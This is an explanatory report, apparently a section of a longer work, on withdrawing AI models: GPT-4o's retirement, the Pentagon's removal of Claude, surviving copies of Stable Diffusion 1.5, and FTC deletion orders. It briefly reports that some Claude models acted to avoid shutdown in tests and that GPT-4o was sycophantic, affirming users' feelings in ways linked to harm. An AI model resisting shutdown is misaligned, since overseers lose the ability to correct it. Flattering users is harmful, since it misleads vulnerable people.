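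The restored March version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. Rolling back an update removes only the faults it introduced. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to allow behaviour problems to block a release, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

### Removed and restored in August 2025

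On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no notice period. They lost the old models as soon as their account received GPT-5, and their existing chats continued with the nearest new model. The old models remained available through the API.

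Many people complained that GPT-5 was worse, partly because the software that chooses which form of GPT-5 should answer a question was broken for much of launch day. Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Some users were therefore comparing GPT-4o with a replacement that was not working properly.

Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It returned that weekend behind a setting for older models, and a few days later to the main menu for all paying users, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models that people relied on in their work "was a mistake", as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The August removal was permanent for free users, who were the majority.

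In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. In effect, this withdrew GPT-4o from some conversations, although users could still select it. Campaigners objected that the model name on the screen did not always change. Their website, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, describes a chat headed "ChatGPT 4o" whose technical data showed that the software was choosing the model automatically. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

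### The retirement of February 2026

When GPT-4o returned, Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Platformer had argued after the August protests that people needed at least several months' notice. OpenAI gave users longer notice for some later retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

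OpenAI said in its announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because newer models had much of what people liked about it, including a choice of friendlier tones, and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said retiring it would allow a greater focus on the models most people used.

The announcement did not mention that GPT-4o might be dangerous, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had also cited the difficulty of containing its potential for harm. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Altman had said in October that GPT-4o was harming some users.

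The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it sounds, because the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by Wu's count, and would feature in most cases from that period even if it were no worse than other models. The April update is better evidence that GPT-4o had a particular problem, because OpenAI itself identified the fault.

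If safety was a major reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, leaving it in the API was a significant gap. Most API customers are probably businesses that have little interest in the model as a companion. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found that some people were using the API to recreate it on their own computers. The people most attached to the model had the strongest reason to do this, and their versions may have lacked the protections that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

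### What 0.1% leaves out

OpenAI did not publish how many people its percentage represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Wall Street Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

The 0.1% figure is also a share of all ChatGPT users, although only people paying at least $20 a month could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid that much, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Those users had to select GPT-4o again from a secondary menu for every new chat. A petition quoted in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, complained that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months.

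A daily figure for ChatGPT leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week and everyone who reached it through the API. It also does not measure how much the model mattered to those who used it every day. Most importantly, OpenAI measured demand after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default and taken it away from free users, so low use was partly a result of the earlier withdrawal.

The figure still supports OpenAI's narrower point about resources. Every model a company offers needs servers, monitoring and safety work, and few people were using GPT-4o. But the figure is a poor estimate of how many people would have kept using the model if it had been easy to choose.

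### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people called its removal a bereavement. One person who used it as a creative partner said that losing it without notice seriously hurt their business.

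Lai also looked at why personal complaints had turned into a campaign. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 52%. This fits the idea that OpenAI provoked people by taking away their choice as well as the model. But the study compares wording within posts, and someone who calls a change "forced" is already close to making a complaint about rights.

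Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among posts that made a demand, the most common, at 46%, was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, while 42% asked for access and only about 1% for compensation or similar redress. The percentages are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts and had checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200.

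Neither study describes ordinary users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes the common complaint that the successors were colder. Even if empathy did not change, users may have noticed other differences. Many users in Lai's study disliked GPT-5's tone or found it less creative, and a model can score as well as its predecessor for empathy while being a less enjoyable companion.

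Some users believed GPT-4o had protected them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, feared that removing it could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

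The victims' lawyers blame much the same quality, GPT-4o's readiness to affirm whatever a user felt. One of them, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI should have acted sooner. If he is right about the danger, waiting also made the withdrawal harder, because people had longer to become attached. That is a reason to act early on a suspected fault, but it does not justify taking a model away overnight from people who already depend on it, unless the danger is immediate.

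The campaign has continued with smaller demands. By 11 October 2026 a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures, 量子位 reported. A separate petition for OpenAI to publish the model's weights had 472. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked for the weights, or at least for a public promise not to delete them. According to 量子位, OpenAI has not responded.

### What remained in December 2026

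GPT-4o did not have a single shutdown date. OpenAI has been closing access in stages.

| Form of access | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free users | August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paying users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version used in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom chatbots on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027, as planned |

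The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and *Deprecations*. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported that the October shutdown of old GPT-4 and o1 versions had gone ahead. It is unclear whether large organisations could still use GPT-4o in June 2026, because OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* then described it as retired but also listed it among the older models that an administrator could turn on.

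The two surviving snapshots are older than the 2025 ChatGPT versions that the campaigners miss, which OpenAI never preserved as dated snapshots for customers. OpenAI retired the text model but left ChatGPT's voice and image features running, which used models built on a similar base.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its usual minimum notice is six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. These models look like ordinary versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason in the announcement for the shorter notice. A few customers may keep access for longer, because OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

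### Products that came back changed

GPT-4o returned in August 2025 because people wanted the same model back. Other AI products have returned only after their makers altered them.

| Product | Withdrawn | Returned | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Luda, Scatter Lab's chatbot | January 2021 | October 2022 | A new model that writes its own replies, and stronger filters |
| Pictures of people in Google's Gemini | February 2024 | From August 2024 | A new image model, with limits on real people and children |
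| Recall, Microsoft's searchable record of a PC's screen | June 2024, before release | Preview in November 2024, general release in April 2025 | Off by default, with encryption and a sign-in check |
| Galactica, Meta's science model | November 2022 | The public demo did not return | None |

The chatbot Lee-Luda made hateful remarks about minorities, and Scatter Lab had built it from private messages that people submitted to another of its apps. The first version chose its replies from stored sentences written by real people, so it could repeat their private details. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021. The later version generated new sentences, which addressed the privacy problem more directly than a filter could have, but the chatbot was unavailable for 21 months.

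Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it produced images such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was inappropriate. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, expected the feature to return within weeks, but it returned after six months, first for paying subscribers.

Microsoft pulled Recall days before customers were due to receive it, so this was a delayed launch rather than a rollback. The feature regularly takes screenshots so that the computer's owner can search them later. Security researchers showed that malware or another user could read the stored record. Microsoft could address this with specific changes, such as encrypting the record and asking owners to confirm their identity before opening it.

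Meta's Galactica was supposed to help scientists, but it wrote false statements and made-up references in the style of a research paper. Language models in 2022 generally did this, so Meta had no simple fix. It closed the demo but left the weights available to download.

### Keeping retired models

A retired model can return only if someone has kept its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or used heavily inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expressed about future models.

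Anthropic gave several reasons for making the retirement of its models less final. Some users value a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models had also acted to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic thought a less final retirement might reduce this risk. It also cited the possibility that models have interests of their own, which it regards as uncertain.

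Anthropic's promise covers storing a model's files but not keeping the model available to users. Storing the files is cheap, whereas keeping a model ready to answer requests takes up servers that could run newer models. Anthropic's users had already shown that they cared about access. According to Platformer, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco in August 2025 for Claude 3 models that the company had recently switched off.

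Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to 量子位, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog after the retirement interview produced a request to go on writing. This arrangement was specific to Opus 3. For most other models, the commitment means that Anthropic could restore them, and the company alone decides whether to do so.

### What developers publish about withdrawal

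*Deployment corrections*, published by O'Brien and colleagues in 2023, proposed procedures that AI companies had barely described in public. It divided the work into four stages: preparing, monitoring, carrying out the correction, and recovering. It advised developers to keep control of access, assign a team to maintain incident response plans, and agree with customers in advance that the developer might restrict or withdraw a model.

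Developers now publish a good deal about planned retirements. OpenAI lists each API model as active, deprecated or shut down, recommends a replacement, and gives the shutdown date in a form that software can read. It warns firms against relying on preview models for essential work unless they can switch at short notice. This covers part of the 2023 advice, because customers know in advance that a model will be retired and roughly how long they have.

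The published rules for an emergency are much less detailed. Under OpenAI's retirement policy, if safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal, the company will give as much notice as it reasonably can. The policy does not specify what level of harm would trigger a withdrawal, who would decide, or how quickly the model should be offline. OpenAI may have internal plans that cover these points, and it could have good reasons to keep some details from attackers. But a hospital or bank that builds on one of its models cannot tell from the policy whether it would have an hour or a month to switch to another.

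## Removing a model that other systems are built on: the US government and Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, and gave the military six months to comply. The military took a little over seven months, and the US was at war for part of that time. The government was a customer removing Claude from software that other companies had built around it, and Anthropic had not retired the model.

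### What has to change along with the model

A model built into other software is harder to replace than a chatbot someone opens in a browser. Suppose an intelligence unit has software that uses a model to extract the places and times mentioned in every incoming report, then plots them on a map. Engineers can connect the software to a new model fairly quickly. But they wrote their instructions for the old one, and the new one may skip a field or present a guess as a fact, and the resulting errors on the map would not be obvious. The engineers have to rewrite the instructions, run old reports through the new model and compare the results. The analysts then have to learn which mistakes to watch for.

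Classified work also requires security approvals. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the case. Before the military uses a new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and compare its answers with benchmarks and with people's answers. A rival's model presumably needs similar checks.

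Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and contractors sold them products that included Claude. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer those products to keep their contracts. Members also had no clear guidance on anything Claude had only helped to make, such as code that stays in a product after the contractor disconnects the model.

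### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon was pressing four AI companies for similar terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

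Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The Pentagon argued that the government decides how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. But the limits had been in force for two years, and Michael did not identify any operation that Anthropic had acted to stop.

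On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

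In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. The military's copies ran on systems that Anthropic could not enter, and the company could not see what users typed. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Without access, Anthropic could not switch Claude off as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the Pentagon had to remove it itself. Unlike Evanston with Flock's cameras, the Pentagon did not depend on its supplier's cooperation, though Amodei had offered to help with a handover.

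### What agencies removed, and by when

Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, and the General Services Administration withdrew it from its AI service for other agencies. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon's deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. CBS News reported that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

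The March memo allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no workable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. It is not publicly known whether she approved any.

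Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal therefore roughly met the April deadline and missed the original one by about a month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

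One possible exception is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. News outlets reported in April that it had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the rest of the department was removing the company's products. It is unclear whether the agency had an exemption or had stopped using Mythos by October.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Claude was then part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses classified data and helps the military find and prioritise targets. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude remained important to the campaign despite the order.

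The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, confirmed part of this on 17 March. He said that US forces were using Anthropic's products in their operations in Iran and that it would take more than a month even to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" but gave no date.

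No public document shows what Claude contributed to any particular strike, whether it recommended targets or only sorted and summarised intelligence, or how thoroughly people checked its output. Anthropic could not answer these questions from its own records because it could not see how the military used Claude.

The US government used Claude in a war for weeks after declaring it an unacceptable risk. This is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage and suggests that the government depended on Claude. Removing part of a targeting system in the first days of a war is also dangerous, and a commander might reasonably have preferred a supplier he distrusted to untested software.

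### What replaced Claude

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military's classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It soon amended the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American reported that OpenAI had at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon may therefore have replaced one supplier that set limits with another, although it is hard to judge from outside how well OpenAI's limits would hold.

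The Pentagon also turned to xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for general staff, which already had Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he was not a neutral source because he had led the failed negotiations. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which did not let staff build agents, so the remark is weak evidence of how the models compare. The Pentagon has not said what the change cost.

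### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each designation had to be challenged in a different court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations. On 27 August, the day the original six months ran out, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law behind that designation, which Congress wrote with sabotage by adversaries in mind, did not cover Anthropic's conduct. As evidence that the government's stated fear was not genuine, she cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

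The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the second designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the court's final ruling on 25 September. The judges held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

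At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability alone would also be a reason to exclude ChatGPT and Grok. The reason for excluding only Claude therefore has to be distrust of Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about whether the government could act on that distrust in this way.

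On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over its contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026)). It was still undecided in the latest reports, from late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

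### The order in law and in practice

| Date in 2026 | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all agencies to stop | Some civilian agencies block Claude that day |
| March | Hegseth designates Anthropic under two laws; a court suspends one designation and Trump's order | US forces use Claude in Iran |
| April | The second designation stays in force | The Pentagon restarts its 180 days |
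| 27 August | The California court rules against the government | Claude is still in some military systems |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation | Most of the classified work has already moved |
| 5 October | No change | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped |

The rulings had little visible effect on the military's removal of Claude. Lin's March order expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by lawful means. Breaking Defense found that a week later, Davies reissued her memo almost word for word but left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The main practical difference was a 27-day extension. Davies may have dropped the description to recast the removal as an ordinary choice of supplier, which would survive a defeat in court.

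The California rulings mattered more outside the military. Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if contractors had to cut all ties with it. MeriTalk reported that after the split decisions in April, Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies but not on defence contracts. But no agency had to take Claude back, and there is no public count of those that did. If Anthropic wins its rehearing, the Pentagon could buy Claude again, but engineers would have to repeat much of the same work to put it back into Maven.

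On the four tests, the use appears to have stopped across most of the Pentagon, though the evidence is officials' statements and press reports rather than an audit. Two months is too short to know whether the stop will last. The government objected to the supplier's terms but wanted the work to continue, and substitutes took over all of it. As for the residue, contractors may still sell products that Claude helped to build, and the military has already acted on whatever analysis Claude supplied during the war. The government never claimed that this analysis was faulty, and so gave no reason to recheck it.

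### What a contract dispute can show about dependence

Trump's order did not affect how well Claude worked, so the Pentagon could keep using it while engineers prepared the alternatives. If testers had found that Claude was inventing coordinates, the Pentagon would have had to choose in March between using bad information and doing without part of Maven during a war. Seven months is therefore a poor guide to how fast the military could drop a faulty model. It is better evidence of how long a replacement takes when the customer is determined, the old model still works and several rivals want the contract. Most hospitals and banks have fewer resources than the Pentagon, but they also have less demanding security requirements.

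The civilian agencies, which were under the same president's order as Stanley, are a more useful comparison. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, because blocking a website or an account requires no substitute, while Stanley needed more than a month just to begin. The war and the approvals for classified work account for some of the difference, so the case does not show how much of it came from embedding. Still, a government that wants to be able to withdraw a model needs to know where its contractors have used it. The health department did not tell staff to work out what depended on Claude until 2 March, after the order to remove it.

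Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, a lesson that does not depend on who was right about the contract. The Pentagon now plans to use several models, which should make the next removal faster, provided engineers keep testing each important program with at least two of them. A contract for a second model would have helped very little in March without a tested connection between that model and Maven.

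## What a withdrawal leaves behind

After an owner switches off an AI system, copies of it may remain, along with the data behind it and the decisions people made with it. With enough money or effort, the owner can undo some of this, but cannot take back a model that strangers have downloaded or give a family back the years it spent in debt because of a false accusation.

### Why a developer cannot recall open weights

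Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer, so the developer can't block them, as OpenAI did with Italian users, or install a fix, as Waymo did on its cars. The developer usually doesn't know who has the files. Deleting the original download page prevents further downloads from it and breaks programs that fetch the model from that address, but doesn't affect existing copies.

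A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer must find each person who breaks it and perhaps sue them in another country. Many users also train a model further on their own pictures or text and publish the result. A common technique, LoRA, produces a small add-on file that changes what the original model generates. These altered models and add-ons have their own names and owners, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss them.

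### The database that was cleaned

LAION-5B was a database of 5.8 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that it included links to known images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that published the database, took it down at once and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

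The repair took eight months (LAION, 2024). Child protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, short codes that identify known abuse images and their web addresses. LAION compared these with hashes of the pictures in its own database, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. They removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead already. The cleaned version also leaves out tens of millions of other entries, so anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new one without learning which links led to abuse.

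This is about as good a repair as a public database can get, but it depends on people choosing to apply it. After the new release, someone reported what looked like the original database in a user's account on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. In *Legal issue(s)*, the staff member yjernite recommended updating or removing the database.

Cleaning the database also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One of those models was an early, lightly filtered version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for making explicit pictures.

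That version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned database. The AI company Runway removed it a few days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, and did not mention child abuse.

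### How long removed models stay available

Other users soon put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on the same site.

| Date | Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | Runway removes the original |
| By 7 September 2024 | A group called "SD v1.5 community" has uploaded a copy |
| April 2025 | The download counter for that copy shows 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | The counter shows 2.36 million |
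| July and August 2026 | At least two more copies are online |

The download count on the model's Hugging Face page fell between April and November 2025, so it must cover a recent period rather than every download since the upload. It probably also includes automated downloads. The figures show that the model was still in heavy use, but not how many people used it or what they made with it.

One of the 2026 copies, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, describes itself as a mirror of the withdrawn original. Another, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, warns that the model dates from 2022 and is several generations behind. Many users will eventually replace an old model with a better one, whether or not the developer withdraws it, but someone who wants Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it has so few filters has little reason to upgrade.

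Runway had withdrawn only its own page, and the copies stayed up. Removal can also be slow when a model breaks a site's rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how people who make sexual deepfakes archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to take them down.

A June 2026 study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed links shared on a 4chan board where users request fake nude pictures. It found 1,451 models that their publishers had labelled as sexual, almost all on a single archive that saves models other sites have removed. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once and could still be downloaded.

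This figure doesn't show what share of all removed models survive, because the researchers counted only working links, and the archive exists to save models of this kind. Some deleted models may have disappeared completely. Removal can also make a model harder for casual users to find. The researchers still conclude that hosting sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, the only time a site can be fairly sure that nobody else has a copy.

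### Orders to delete an algorithm

A company that keeps its models on its own servers can delete them, and a regulator can order it to. The FTC has ordered deletion when a company trained a model on data it had obtained illegally or by deception. Deleting only the data would let the company keep what the model had learned from it. Lawyers call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", and Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users.

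Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, settled a similar case in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users, who could not switch it off. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, then kept them indefinitely. Everalbum had used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology.

The settlement gave the company 30 days to delete photos and videos from deactivated accounts. Within 90 days it also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information. Without the words "or in part", a company could mix a million improperly obtained photos with ten million others and argue that the resulting model was mostly legitimate.

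In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to similar terms over Kurbo, its weight loss app for children as young as eight. According to the FTC (2022), the company had collected children's personal information without their parents' permission and kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked WW to delete it. WW had to destroy the information unless parents now consented, destroy any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million. It also had to delete future data on children under 13 within a year of their last use of the app.

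These orders work only on copies that the company controls. A customer that has dropped a product has no such power over its supplier, as cities found when they tried to recover their data from Flock. The deletion clause in Everalbum's order does not mention copies of a model that customers might already have.

### How the FTC checks a deletion

The main evidence of deletion is a sworn statement from Everalbum. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the company, a false statement would be perjury. The FTC can also demand records within ten days, interview employees who agree to talk, and pose as a customer. The order lasts at least 20 years, but it does not require an outside expert to search the company's servers, and such a search could still miss a copy on a backup disk.

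The public usually sees even less. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, people previously had to file freedom of information requests to get compliance reports of this kind. After the group objected, the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's report.

By the time of that report, in 2022, the company had renamed itself Paravision. It told the FTC that it had submitted the required statements confirming deletion, but the discussion of deletion did not list the models it had destroyed. Paravision was still selling face recognition to businesses and governments. It said it had trained this technology only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from suppliers who had to obtain consent. If that is true, the order removed the models Everalbum had built from its customers' photos, and the company's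 engineers built others without those photos. The same order could end a product at a company with no other source of data.

Destroying a whole model is an expensive remedy when only a small part of its training data was unlawful. Researchers are therefore developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. But *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that later training can bring that influence back. It recommends repeating the tests after each major change, so a company can't prove with a single test at a deadline that the removal will last.

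### The FTC's retreat from deletion orders

The FTC used deletion orders in several more cases, up to Rite Aid's in December 2023, but has since become reluctant to impose them. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that such orders were seen as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. The FTC had not required deletion in a recent children's privacy settlement with Disney or in a settlement with the dating site OkCupid released that day.

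In 2014, OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, to train face recognition models. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, but it certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the data. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

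The deletion came 12 years after Clarifai received the photos and almost seven years after a newspaper article prompted the FTC to investigate. Even if it was complete, it could not undo whatever customers had already done with the models. But it does show that scrutiny can lead a company to delete a model without an order.

The FTC can also withdraw an order it has already made. It had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews, but withdrew the order partly because it had come to think that the order burdened AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). The order did not require Rytr to delete a model. A deletion order is harder to reverse than a restriction on what a company may sell, because a company that has destroyed a model can't simply get it back if the FTC withdraws the order.

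### Decisions that nobody reopened

Johnson and colleagues found that most owners that abandoned a system after using it left its past decisions in place. For example, the researchers know of no company that went back to the CVs its software had rejected. Most owners also paid no compensation, and none in the researchers' collection compensated people for non-financial harm, such as distress or damaged relationships. Where an owner did correct past decisions or pay compensation, a court case had often forced it to. Idaho restored care budgets under a settlement, and Arkansas paid only the people who had sued.

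Reopening decisions can be expensive and may expose the owner to claims. It can also require information the owner no longer has. A company that has deleted its rejected applications can't screen them again, and even if it could, the jobs have already gone to other people.

### The exam grades that were reissued

Britain's 2020 exam grades are a rare case in which a withdrawn system's decisions were replaced for everyone. Exams were cancelled that summer because of the pandemic, so schools in England sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. An algorithm from the regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the grades, largely to match each school's past results. It lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. A strong student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly.

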